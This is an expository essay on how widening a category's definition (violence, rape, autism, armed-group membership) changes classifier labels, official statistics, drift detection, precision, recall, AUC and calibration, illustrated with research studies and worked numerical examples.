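A deeper objection is that there may be no fact about whether an unexpected case has the attribute. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of concepts *open texture*. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his example of an animal that looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this animal is one. People can reduce ordinary vagueness by drawing a line, for instance by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. Open texture remains because people can't draw lines in advance for cases they haven't imagined.

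Many philosophers make an exception for natural kinds, such as gold, and expect science to settle the doubtful cases. Scientists once identified gold by its spectrum and now define it by its atomic number, but intuitively their concept of gold has stayed the same. Shapiro and Roberts reply that it is unclear what makes a word the name of a natural kind, and that the right classification depends on its purpose. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. "Member of an armed group" is more like "mother", another of their examples, than like "gold". People could assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, until medicine made it possible for these to be two different women. When such an assumption fails, people can decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word have two senses, or coin new terms, such as "gestational mother".

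Open texture gives an authority some freedom, but only over cases that earlier usage left open. Suppose a programmer abroad, who has never met a fighter, guides an armed group's drones for pay. The army may have to decide whether the programmer is a member, and its decision need not reveal or distort what "member" already meant. But people who understood the old rule would have had no doubt that paying a toll didn't make the lorry driver a member, so including the driver overrules an existing answer.

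### Changing the subject

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson criticised Rudolf Carnap's method of replacing imprecise everyday concepts with more exact ones. Strawson objected that an answer using the new concept changes the subject, because it doesn't answer the question people had asked using the old one. If he is right, the same objection would seem to apply to any redefinition, including one that improves on the old definition.

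Cappelen thinks a topic can survive a change in a word's meaning. Two people who call Jill smart may be comparing her with slightly different groups, yet we can truthfully report that both said Jill is smart. In the same way, people who used "family" before and after its meaning shifted were all talking about families. In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, a reply to critics, Cappelen adds that the uses of a word can share a topic without having a common feature or function. They are connected by their history and by what the people in a conversation are willing to treat as the same topic.

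Sundell's *Changing the Subject* (2020) accepts this as an answer to the everyday form of Strawson's objection, but not to the theoretical form. If two speakers use "family" to cover different things, one can say "families are G" and the other "families are not G", and both can be true. Cappelen grants that some interpreters care about such differences, but denies that their viewpoint is superior. Most people care about disagreements in the ordinary sense, and even fight wars over them.

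But the differences that Cappelen leaves to philosophers are the ones that matter to someone reading statistics or a classifier's scores. Vice's *One Violent Crime in the US Keeps Trending Up While Others Drop* compared the FBI's estimate of 85,141 rapes in 2012, under the old definition, with more than 113,000 in 2013, under the new one, and said the number had shot up. Both figures are about rape in Cappelen's sense, but the difference of about a third between them doesn't measure a rise in rape, and the FBI had warned readers not to treat it as one. According to Reason's *Rape Numbers Rise Along With FBI's 'More Inclusive Definition' of Rape*, the number rose by 2.4% from 2013 to 2014 under the old definition. Under the new one, it rose by 2.6%, from 113,695 to 116,645.

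McPherson and Plunkett offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They ask separately whether people can still communicate smoothly with a word, whether it still represents what mattered to them, and whether the inferences they used to draw from it still work. How much each counts towards having the same topic depends on the interests of the people involved. A campaigner may care most that "rape" still refers to a grave wrong. A nurse looking at a classifier's flag needs the old inferences to hold, and a shared history doesn't guarantee that.

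One remedy is to give every new meaning a new word. Cappelen rejects this as a general policy, because old words have effects that reformers may want to keep and because they connect new discussions to earlier ones. The FBI compromised by keeping the word "rape" and printing separate columns for the "legacy" and "revised" definitions in many of its tables.

### Checking the old relations

One argument for widening a concept is that the wider version explains more. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a person's beliefs include some information the person can reach only with an external device. In a passage Cappelen quotes, they argued that this wider notion is more unified and more useful in explanation. A similar test is possible for an official category. Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other things, so one can check whether the wider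 category keeps the relations the narrower one had.

The most direct way to tell whether a broader definition names a different thing is to compare the added cases with the core cases on facts the definition doesn't use. If patients who only threaten go on to injure people about as often as patients who attack, the hospital has probably found more cases of the same thing, but if they injure no more people than other patients do, it has probably added cases of something else.

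Results in between are harder to interpret, because lowering a cut-off also weakens a category's relations to other traits. Suppose people with a diagnosis used to score 10 points higher than everyone else on a severity scale, but score only 6 points higher after clinicians lower the cut-off. The gap in every trait that rises steadily with severity should then shrink to 60% of its previous size. If the gap disappears for some traits and stays the same for others, the added cases probably differ in kind and not just in degree.

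The relations worth checking are ones that people discovered, such as how often victims suffer lasting injury, rather than ones that the old definition guaranteed. For example, the FBI's old definition of rape covered only female victims, so every recorded victim was female. The new definition also covers male victims, but their appearance in the data isn't evidence that the construct changed, because the old definition had excluded them.

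### Shrinking differences in autism research

Rødgaard and colleagues applied a test of this kind to autism. They extracted the results of individual studies from 11 meta-analyses, covering 27,723 people, that compared people with and without an autism diagnosis. They checked whether the gap between the two groups had changed with the year of publication. They expressed each gap as an *effect size*, which is usually the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. For comparison, they ran a similar analysis on schizophrenia, which is also a varied condition but whose measured rate had remained stable.

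| Difference between the groups | Autism: change in effect size per year | Schizophrenia: change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions | −0.028 | – |
| Working out what others think | −0.045 | −0.008 |
| Planning | −0.067 | – |
| Switching between rules | −0.013 (not significant) | – |
| Holding back a response | −0.003 (not significant) | +0.011 |
| P3b, an electrical response of the brain | −0.048 | – |
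| Brain size (for schizophrenia, volume of grey matter) | −0.047 | +0.008 |

All seven gaps shrank for autism, five of them by a statistically significant amount. For those five, the average effect size fell by 45% to more than 80% between 2000 and 2015. The gap in switching between rules also shrank significantly when Rødgaard and colleagues excluded the results of one study that had later failed to replicate. None of the three trends for schizophrenia was significant.

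Wider diagnosis isn't the only possible explanation for the decline. Because journals prefer striking results, early studies tend to report inflated effects, and small studies can too. Rødgaard and colleagues found an unusually large first result for only one of the tasks, and the decline remained when they excluded it. Their analysis also accounted for sample size. Neither ratings of study quality nor differences in IQ between the groups explained the trend. Published effect sizes have been falling throughout biomedicine, but about ten times more slowly. Small changes to the tasks over the years are harder to rule out.

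If wider diagnosis caused the decline, official redefinition can't fully explain it, because the decline was gradual and happened mostly between 1994 and 2013, while a single edition of the DSM was in force. Rødgaard and colleagues think clinicians may have come to accept milder forms of each symptom, as the Swedish figures suggest. They also mention attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which the older manual treated as an alternative to autism, whereas the 2013 edition allows both diagnoses. Clinicians may mistake the social effects of severe ADHD for autism. Both conditions involve trouble with executive functions, such as planning, switching between rules and holding back a response. Including more people with ADHD could therefore explain why the decline seemed smaller for these three abilities as a group, although the gap in planning alone shrank fastest of all.

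If clinicians lowered the cut-off, the autism category would now include milder cases of the same condition, whereas if they mistook ADHD for autism, it would now mix two conditions. The uneven declines hint at a mixture, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it. Examining the added cases separately would help, but the published averages don't show which participants would not have been diagnosed under the older practice. Rødgaard and colleagues compared studies limited to people with a diagnosis of "autism" with studies that included other diagnoses on the spectrum, and found no significant difference in the size of the gaps.

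The pioneers of the autism spectrum concept argued that research on narrow subtypes has limited value because its findings apply to only a few people. Rødgaard and colleagues answer that averaging across a broad group can hide several different mechanisms. They suggest dividing participants by features such as delayed speech and studying the subgroups both separately and together.

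## How redefinition differs from other shifts, and why it is silent

Rødgaard and colleagues could detect the change in the autism category because researchers kept measuring newly diagnosed people. The owners of a classifier often have no new labels to compare with its scores, but they can still use software that raises an alarm when the incoming data change. Whether this software can detect a redefinition depends on what kind of change a redefinition is.

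### Three kinds of shift

Let X stand for a case's features and Y for its label. The *joint distribution*, P(X, Y), gives the probability of each combination of features and label. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, recommend the term *dataset shift* for any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one a classifier meets in use. There are two ways to split the joint distribution into parts:

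P(X, Y) = P(Y∣X) × P(X) = P(X∣Y) × P(Y)

In the psychiatric hospital, P(X) describes which kinds of admission form are common, and P(Y∣X) is the chance that a patient with a given form ends up with the label "violent". P(Y) is the base rate, and P(X∣Y) describes what the forms of violent and non-violent patients look like. The usual names for shifts depend on which part changes:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
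|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y∣X) | A classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs has to sort cartoons |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X∣Y) | A disease becomes more common but causes the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | P(Y∣X) | P(X), in the simplest case | A new tax law alters which taxpayers count as compliant |

The cartoon and disease examples come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. The tax law example comes from *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015).

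Authors use these names inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found writers who used "concept drift" for any dataset shift, and one definition of "covariate shift" that requires P(Y∣X) to change, although most require it to stay the same. Webb and colleagues also use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. They call a change in P(Y∣X) "class drift" or "prior probability shift", but Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the second name for label shift. Some researchers have called concept shift "class definition change", by which they meant any change in P(Y∣X) with P(X) fixed, whether or not anyone had changed a definition.

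Some of the disagreement affects how a redefinition is classified. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate problems in which the features cause the label, such as card fraud, from problems in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. For diseases, their definition of concept shift requires P(X∣Y) to change while the base rate, P(Y), stays the same. Widening a diagnosis breaks this condition because it also raises the base rate. The change then falls into a leftover group in which P(X∣Y) and P(Y) both change, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered rare and, at the time, "impossible to solve". Webb and colleagues doubt the value of such causal conditions, because in many real tasks some features influence the class while the class influences others. Their term "pure class drift", for a change in P(Y∣X) with P(X) fixed, covers a widened diagnosis.

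### A concept shift caused by a rule

Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, calls a change that comes directly from a revised definition *rule-induced concept shift*. Suppose a bank treats any transaction above 5,000 as suspicious, then lowers the limit to 3,000. A payment of 4,000 made last year now has a different correct label, though its record hasn't changed. Payments below 3,000 or above 5,000 keep their labels. How much the rule changes is therefore a poor guide to how many cases are affected. If customers rarely make payments between 3,000 and 5,000, almost every label stays the same.

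The rule may depend on facts that the classifier never sees. Lamaakal distinguishes the full record, to which the rule applies, from the features available when the classifier has to make a prediction. The hospital's rule, for example, concerns what patients do in their first 30 days, while its classifier has only the admission form. For patients whose forms show the same features x, a wider definition has this effect:

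new P(Y = yes∣x) = old P(Y = yes∣x) + P(added case∣x)

If 10% of a group of similar patients attack someone and another 15% only make threats, widening the definition of "violent" to include threats raises their chance of counting as violent from 10% to 25%. The unchanged classifier still gives them a score of about 0.10.

One way to recognise a redefinition is to take a case from before the change, leave its record as it was, and check whether its correct label is now different. Several other changes make a classifier's scores misleading in similar ways, but they don't change the correct label of an unaltered record.

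### Reforms that leave risk scores too high

American judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial often see a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. More than 60% of Americans live in places that use such tools, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). These places often adopt the tools alongside other reforms, which makes the tools' effects hard to isolate.

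The reforms can also make the scores wrong. If a court starts sending text-message reminders, fewer defendants will miss their court dates, but a tool trained on older records will keep predicting the old rate. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), John Logan Koepke and David Robinson call such outputs "zombie predictions". They result from concept shift, because P(Y∣X) has fallen. The definition of a missed court date has not changed, so every old record still has the right label.

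If a court widened the definition, for example by counting everyone who arrives an hour late, the old scores would be too low instead. The two changes can offset each other, which hides both. Suppose a tool gives a large group of defendants a score of 0.20. Reminders reduce the share who never appear to 12%, but the court now also counts another 8% who arrive late. The total is 20%, so the tool looks perfectly calibrated, although it overestimates how many people will never appear and was not trained to predict lateness.

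### Annotators who widen a category unprompted

People who label cases can widen a category while the written rule stays the same. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each dot was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. Students who saw a steady mix judged the last 200 dots as they had judged the first 200, but those who saw fewer blue dots over time began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

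The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues told students that blue dots would become less common, and when the drop was sudden. It also persisted when they asked students to judge each colour consistently and offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common, students narrowed the category instead.

Levari and colleagues found the same pattern with more complex categories. They asked 48 students to judge whether faces were threatening, and made threatening faces rare for about half of them. Those students began to see more neutral faces as threats, while the others judged as before. Another 84 students acted as ethics reviewers for 240 short research proposals. Students who saw clearly unethical proposals fall from a third of the total to about 4% began to reject more of the ambiguous ones, which included a plan to give people a supposed itch remedy that causes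 itching.

A platform could create similar conditions by accident. If its classifier removes the most hateful posts before annotators see them, the annotators may start to label rude posts as hateful. A classifier retrained on their labels would then learn the wider category, even though nobody had changed the guidelines.

How likely this is depends on how the annotators work. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 people without medical training to pick out blasts, abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. Blasts made up half the images at first and a fifth later. When participants learned after each answer whether they were right, they became less willing to call a cell a blast as blasts grew rarer. Without feedback, they changed little or not at all. Lyu and colleagues also reviewed earlier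 experiments and conclude that the widening is reliable when people get no feedback, don't know how common the target is, and have no clear standard for it. Where the standard is somewhat clearer, the results are mixed.

"Hateful" has a less clear standard than "90 days overdue", so it is more likely to widen in this way. But annotators who know that hateful posts are rare may narrow the category instead. The effect can also be small. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, asked 138 students whether statements such as "A person has few social contacts and tends to withdraw" described part of a mental illness. Making clear cases rarer widened the students' concept slightly (p = 0.02), but the study had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

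Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce this widening by itself. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a sequence of correctly labelled examples in which one category became rare. On a test with the same imbalance, the network correctly labelled nearly all examples of the common category but only 61% of the rare one, so it was applying the rare label too seldom.

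When annotators widen a category, an old case may get a new label, just as it would after a redefinition, but nobody decided on the change and no document records it. Another difference, in Levari and colleagues' experiments, is that a change in the cases caused the widening. Software that monitors a platform's incoming posts could detect that the clear cases are disappearing, even if it couldn't detect how the annotators were responding.

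### Random errors and outdated tests

Random labelling errors are easier to tell from a redefinition. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong label for 5% of patients, chosen at random. In a group of whom 10% attack someone, 14% will be labelled "violent", made up of 95% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else. In a group of whom 90% attack someone, the figure will be 86%. The errors move both rates towards 50% but don't change which group looks more dangerous, and a second clerk who checks the incident notes independently will catch most of them.

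Widening a definition makes old labels wrong only for the added cases, which the old rule put outside the category. Extra checking doesn't help if the clerks apply the old rule, because even careful clerks would all give the threatening patient the same outdated label.

A score's meaning can also change without anyone changing a rule or making a mistake. *When the Target Domain Changes* (Gui, 2026) discusses English tests such as TOEFL and IELTS, which universities use to judge whether applicants can study in English. Candidates take these tests without help, but students increasingly use AI to read, translate, draft and revise. This creates a mismatch between the ability the tests measure and the abilities academic work requires, which Gui calls *AI-mediated construct drift*.

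Gui uses Kane's method to find where the argument from score to decision weakens. A good score still supports the claim that someone can do certain tasks in English unaided, but it gives less support to the claim that they are ready for courses in which AI assistance is normal. As one remedy, Gui proposes a test in which every candidate uses the same AI assistant within fixed limits. Gui's argument is conceptual and offers no new data. Studies Gui cites had already found that English scores only partly predict university results, and that how well they do so varies by test and subject, so a further weakening could be hard to see.

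Construct drift is nearly the reverse of redefinition. In construct drift, the test and its marking scheme stay fixed while the demands on students change, so an old answer sheet would get the same mark today. When a hospital redefines violence, its patients and its nurses' work may stay the same, but an old record can get a different label.

### Why monitoring software misses a redefinition

Suppose the hospital widens "violent" to include threats, keeps the same classifier f, and goes on admitting the same kinds of patient. Every month, monitoring software examines the admission forms, X₁ to Xₙ, and their scores, f(X₁) to f(Xₙ). It reduces them to a single number T, such as the average score or the share of patients over 60, and raises an alarm if T exceeds a limit c. This software can't detect the redefinition:

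1. A month's forms have the same distribution before and after the announcement, because the announcement changed neither who arrives nor what the forms record.
2. The classifier calculates each score from a form by a fixed formula, so the forms and scores taken together also have the same distribution as before.
3. The software calculates T from the forms and scores by a fixed formula, so T has the same distribution as before, and the probability that T exceeds c is the same.

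That probability is the software's false-alarm rate. If the software used to give a false alarm in 1% of months, it will still do so, and any alarm soon after the announcement will be a coincidence. This is because only the label Y changed, and the calculation doesn't use Y. A larger hospital or a more sophisticated T would not help, because the proof holds for any number of forms and any way of summarising them.

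Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which God decides that all cats are now dogs and all dogs are now cats. The pictures that reach a classifier stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from them.

Old labels don't reveal the redefinition either. If the hospital reruns its classifier on the test records it set aside years ago, with their original labels, it will get the same accuracy as before.

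Comparing this with label shift shows how misleading it can be. Dive into Deep Learning describes how to estimate a new base rate from a classifier's outputs alone. Suppose the hospital's classifier flags 60% of the patients who will attack someone and 10% of the rest. When 10% of patients are attackers, it flags 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 15% of patients. If the flagged share later rises to 20%, the hospital can solve 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.20 and conclude that the share of attackers, p, has doubled to 20%. This works if attackers have become more common but are otherwise like earlier attackers.

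Now suppose attackers stay at 10% of patients and the hospital widens its definition to include patients who only make threats, who are another 10%. The base rate again doubles to 20%. But the classifier still flags 15% of patients, so the method still gives 10%.

Research on drift detection treats the two situations separately. According to *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023), supervised detectors look for changes in the boundaries between classes, usually by tracking a classifier's errors on labelled cases. Unsupervised detectors track the distribution of the data without labels. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes these as very different problems. Indrė Žliobaitė's *Change with Delayed Labeling* (2010) analyses which changes can be detected before the new labels arrive.

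*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that some common unsupervised detectors can also miss real changes in the data they monitor if the changes follow certain patterns. A different method might detect those changes, but no method can detect a redefinition from data that the redefinition leaves unchanged. An unsupervised detector that raises no alarm in that case is working correctly.

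A supervised detector can detect a redefinition only from labels that follow the new rule. The hospital has to wait 30 days after an admission before it can be sure that a patient is not "violent". If staff, out of habit, keep recording only attacks, the new labels will match the old ones and the detector will not detect the change.

### When something does show

The proof assumes that the distribution of completed forms stays the same, but a new policy can change it. Once threats count as violence, the police may bring in more people who have threatened someone. Staff may also begin to record earlier threats under the question about earlier assaults, and the same formula would then give higher scores to patients with a history of threats. People may also change their behaviour, as the EBA expected habitual late payers to do once lateness had consequences. Any of these changes could set off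 an alarm, but the alarm would show only that the inputs had changed, and someone would still have to find out why.

The proof also assumes that the classifier stays the same. If the hospital relabels its records and retrains the classifier on them, the scores will generally rise, because more of the records are now labeled "violent". A monitor that compares the new scores with last year's will probably detect the rise. But its operators expect scores to change when they install a new version, and may reset the monitor to treat the new scores as normal. Someone who sees only the higher scores can't tell whether the hospital widened its definition or retrained on a period with more attacks.

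The most direct evidence of a redefinition is usually the text of the new rule. Lamaakal argues that waiting for prediction errors to reveal a written rule change wastes available information, and instead compares the old and new rules to find which stored records need new labels. Legislatures publish their laws and medical panels publish their criteria, so the owners of a classifier can often learn of a change before it takes effect. But an army or a platform may keep its rules private, and a nurse who reads the scores may never see even a public rule. A hospital can learn from the new text only which patients now count as violent. It needs data to find out how many such patients it admits and what scores they get.

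## How widening a category changes the numbers

The hospital needs data to find out how many of its patients only make threats. But it can work out in advance which figures a wider definition will raise and which could rise or fall, because they all depend on one simple sum.

### Core cases plus added cases

Every member of the new category is either a core case or an added case, and none is both, because the added cases are the ones the old rule left out. The probability that a patient with the features x belongs to the new category is therefore the sum of two separate probabilities:

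P(new∣x) = P(core∣x) + P(added∣x)

The old classifier estimates the probability that a case fits the old definition. A retrained classifier estimates that probability plus the probability that the case is one of those added by the wider definition. The same addition works for all cases with a given score, all flagged cases and the whole population, so the new base rate is the old base rate plus the share of added cases.

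If the old scores were well calibrated, each one is now a minimum for the probability that a patient belongs to the wider category. Among patients with an old score of 0.8, at least 80% will attack or threaten someone. A well-calibrated score from the retrained classifier is a maximum for the probability of an attack. A retrained score of 0.8 could mean a 0.78 chance of an attack and a 0.02 chance of threats alone, or a 0.02 chance of an attack and a 0.78 chance of threats alone. Low retrained scores are more informative about attacks, since a patient with a 5% chance of attacking or threatening someone has at most a 5% chance of attacking.

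The sum assumes that no case leaves the category. Some redefinitions also drop cases, and one then has to subtract them. This can happen when the criteria change in kind. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives sepsis as an example of such a change, since doctors used to define it by signs of inflammation and now define it by organ dysfunction. The net change in a category's size can then hide larger movements in and out. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three language models label the same texts under the 2021 and 2024 definitions of "protest" used by the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States. The share labelled as protests fell by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the model, but those figures alone don't show how many texts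 left the category and how many joined it.

### A million people under two definitions

A classifier's owners can adopt a wider definition in four ways. They may keep the old model and evaluate it against new labels, or retrain it on those labels. If they can't retrain it, they may lower its threshold so that it flags more people. They may also reinterpret the old score under the new definition without collecting new labels.

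In this invented example, an army screens 1,000,000 people for membership of an armed group. Under the old definition, 10,000 of them are members, and the wider definition adds 30,000.

| | Old model | Old model, lower threshold | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core cases flagged (of 10,000) | 8,000 | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Added cases flagged (of 30,000) | 3,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| Others flagged (of 960,000) | 4,800 | 19,600 | 9,600 |
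| Total flagged | 15,800 | 34,600 | 34,600 |
| Precision, old definition | 51% | 26% | 20% |
| Precision, new definition | 70% | 43% | 72% |
| Recall, old definition | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Recall, new definition | 27.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

When the army judges the old model by the new labels, its precision rises from 51% to 70%, because 3,000 people who used to count as false alarms now count as members. This doesn't show that the model improved, since widening a definition can never lower precision if the flags stay the same. The precision of flagging people at random also rises, from 1% to 4%, so the old model goes from being 51 times as precise as random flagging to only 17 times.

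Widening the category lowers recall from 80% to 27.5%. The model flags 80% of the core cases but only 10% of the added cases, which are three times as numerous, and the new recall is the weighted average of these two rates. Recall would have risen if the model had flagged more than 80% of the added cases.

The average also depends on the number of added cases. In another region with 10,000 core cases but only 5,000 added ones, the same model with the same two rates would have a recall of 57%. Recall is unaffected by how common a category is only while the make-up of the category stays the same. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives an example with a similar effect among the cases outside a category. A classifier sorts cases into classes A, B and C, and it mistakes a quarter of the Cs, but none of the Bs, for As. If the Cs grow from half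 to three-quarters of the cases outside A, the share of those cases that the classifier correctly keeps out of A falls from 87.5% to 81.25%, although the classifier is the same.

The retrained model does better than the old one on both new-definition measures, so it would score higher on an ordinary test. But it finds 1,000 fewer core cases, and only 20% of the people it flags are core cases, compared with 51% before. Precision under the new definition is similar, at 70% for the old model and 72% for the retrained one, but core cases make up 73% of the members that the old model flags and 28% of those that the retrained model flags. A soldier who learned from experience that about half of flagged people take orders from the group's commanders would now find that only a fifth do.

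Retraining can make a classifier miss core cases it used to catch, because training usually gives every positive label the same weight. With three added cases for every core case, training fits the formula mostly to the added cases. A more flexible formula or a lower threshold might recover the lost core cases, but someone who checks only the figures for the new definition wouldn't know that any were missing.

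In the middle column, the army lowers the old model's threshold until it flags as many people as the retrained one. The 18,800 extra flags go to 1,000 core cases, 3,000 added cases and 14,800 people in neither group. The old model ranks people by their resemblance to core cases. Lowering the threshold flags more people from the same ranking, so it finds added cases only to the extent that they resemble core cases.

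If the army just renames the score, the counts stay the same as in the first column, but nobody calculates the figures for the new definition. The model's documentation still lists a precision of 51% and a recall of 80%, which are correct for the old definition. The renaming matters most for the 984,200 people without a flag. Of these, 2,000 (0.2%) are members under the old definition and 29,000 (almost 3%) are members under the new one. A soldier who assumes that unflagged people aren't members will now be wrong more than 14 times as often.

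### When the ranking survives

Many users care more about how a classifier ranks cases than about the exact scores. Whether the old ranking still works after a redefinition depends on where the added cases fall. Researchers who study labelling errors have worked out much of the relevant mathematics by comparing "clean" labels with "corrupted" ones. Their formulas don't depend on which labels are right, so one can treat the old labels as clean and the new ones as corrupted without implying that the new rule is a mistake.

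In the simplest case, the authority relabels old non-members at a constant rate r, whatever their features. Let p be the old probability of membership for people with features x. Non-members make up 1 − p of these people, so the added cases make up r(1 − p), and the sum becomes:

P(new∣x) = p + r(1 − p) = r + (1 − r)p

If the wider definition takes in 20% of former non-members, whatever their old probability, then old probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 become 0.28, 0.60 and 0.92. The gaps between them shrink by 20%, but their order stays the same. Anyone whose old probability was above 0.375 is now more likely than not to be a member. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues analyse a more general case in which members can also lose their labels at a constant rate. They prove that the most accurate classifiers for the original and changed labels differ only in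 their thresholds.

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) extends this to ranking. In a family of problems that includes constant-rate relabelling, the ranking with the best AUC on the corrupted labels also has the best AUC on the clean ones. The same holds for the classifier with the lowest *balanced error*, which averages the share of members a classifier misses and the share of non-members it flags. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) gives this robustness as a reason both measures are popular when labels are unreliable.

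But the AUC itself goes down even when the ranking is still the best possible. If the added cases are a random selection of old non-members and make up a share α of the new category, the formula that Menon and colleagues derive reduces to:

new AUC = (1 − α) × old AUC + α/2

Suppose the army's 30,000 added cases were a random selection of this kind, so that α is 0.75. An AUC of 0.95 would then fall to 0.61. If 0.95 was the best achievable AUC under the old definition, 0.61 is the best under the new one. Retraining can't raise it, because the features don't distinguish the added cases from everyone else outside the core.

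An authority would get this result if it chose its new members by lottery. In practice it usually widens a definition to include a particular kind of case, so some non-members are much more likely to be added than others. Let r(x) be the share of non-members with features x whom the new rule adds. The chance that someone with those features still falls outside the category is:

1 − P(new∣x) = (1 − r(x)) × (1 − p)

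If r(x) never falls as p rises, the first factor cannot grow and the second must shrink. As long as r(x) stays below 1, the chance of falling outside the widened category therefore shrinks too, and the order stays the same. The assumption that r(x) never falls is plausible when the authority lowers a cut-off, because people just below the old cut-off often resemble those above it.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a related result for labels that change in both directions, most often in borderline cases. They also show how the order of the probabilities can change. Suppose the new rule adds half of the non-members whose old probability was at most 0.5, and nobody else. An old probability of 0.4 becomes 0.7, while 0.6 stays the same.

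The order can also reverse when the added cases cluster among people with particular features. Imagine that the hospital's admission forms distinguish these two groups:

| Patients | Attack someone | Only make threats | "Violent" under the wider definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with an earlier assault | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Those who arrive confused | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Patients with an earlier assault are 0.25 ahead on attacks, but confused patients are 0.50 ahead on threats alone, so confused patients have the higher total. If only one nurse is free, staff would send that nurse to a patient with an earlier assault under the old classifier's ranking, but to a confused patient under the retrained one's. Each ranking is correct for the labels its classifier was trained on.

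These results concern true probabilities, which a trained formula only approximates. The 2016 paper notes that its guarantee for classification may fail for a restricted type of formula, such as a weighted sum of the features. A simple classifier may therefore rank cases differently after retraining even when the order of their true probabilities hasn't changed.

### What happens to calibration

After the definition is widened, a well-calibrated old score is too low by exactly the share of people with that score who were added to the category. In the army's population, calibrated old scores would average 1%, but 4% of people are now members. Adding three percentage points to every score would correct the average, but it would correct each score only if the added cases were equally common at every score. If the authority relabels the same fraction r of non-members at every score, a score of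 p is too low by r(1 − p), so the error is largest for the lowest scores. With r at 0.2, a score of 0.05 is 0.19 too low, while a score of 0.90 is 0.02 too low.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes a standard correction for a change in the base rate. It updates each probability using the ratio of the new base rate to the old one. With two classes, this multiplies the *odds* of membership, p/(1 − p), by a fixed number. If the base rate rises from 1% to 4%, that number is 4.125.

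This correction assumes label shift, in which only the proportions of the classes change, as Lecestre (2025) explains in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*. Widening a category usually breaks this assumption, because the new members don't look like the old ones. The table compares the corrected scores with the true probabilities when the army's 30,000 added cases are a random selection of old non-members:

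| Old score | Score after the base-rate correction | True probability under the new definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The correction is right only for people whose old score equaled the old base rate. It raises higher scores far too much and lower scores far too little, because it assumes the extra members resemble core cases. It also relies on there being more people with high scores, as there would be if core cases had become more common. But the people and their old scores have not changed, so the corrected scores average less than the new base rate of 4% unless the old scores are all equal.

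Retraining on enough correct new labels can restore calibration for the new category. But anyone who reads the retrained score as the probability of a core case will overestimate that probability by the share of added cases. Among confused patients, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.65 corresponds to a 0.05 chance of an attack.

### Why a fixed threshold stops working

Suppose the hospital flags every patient whose probability of being "violent" is at least 0.10. It then widens the definition, which relabels a random 20% of non-violent patients as violent (r = 0.20), retrains the classifier and keeps the threshold. Every patient now has a probability of at least 0.20, so the hospital flags everyone. To flag the same patients as before, it would have to raise the threshold to r + (1 − r) × 0.10 = 0.28.

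Menon and colleagues (2015) give a general formula for converting thresholds like this, but using it usually requires knowing how often labels changed. If that rate varies with the features, there may be no single threshold that works. For example, with the old scores, a threshold of 0.10 flagged patients with an earlier assault (0.30) but not confused patients (0.05). With the retrained scores, any threshold low enough to flag patients with an earlier assault (0.40) also flags confused patients (0.65).

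Widening a category only pushes probabilities up, so even a threshold of 50% can flag people it used to leave out. Random errors that affect both classes equally move probabilities towards 50% instead, so, as Hand shows, a threshold of 50% stays correct and only other thresholds need to change.

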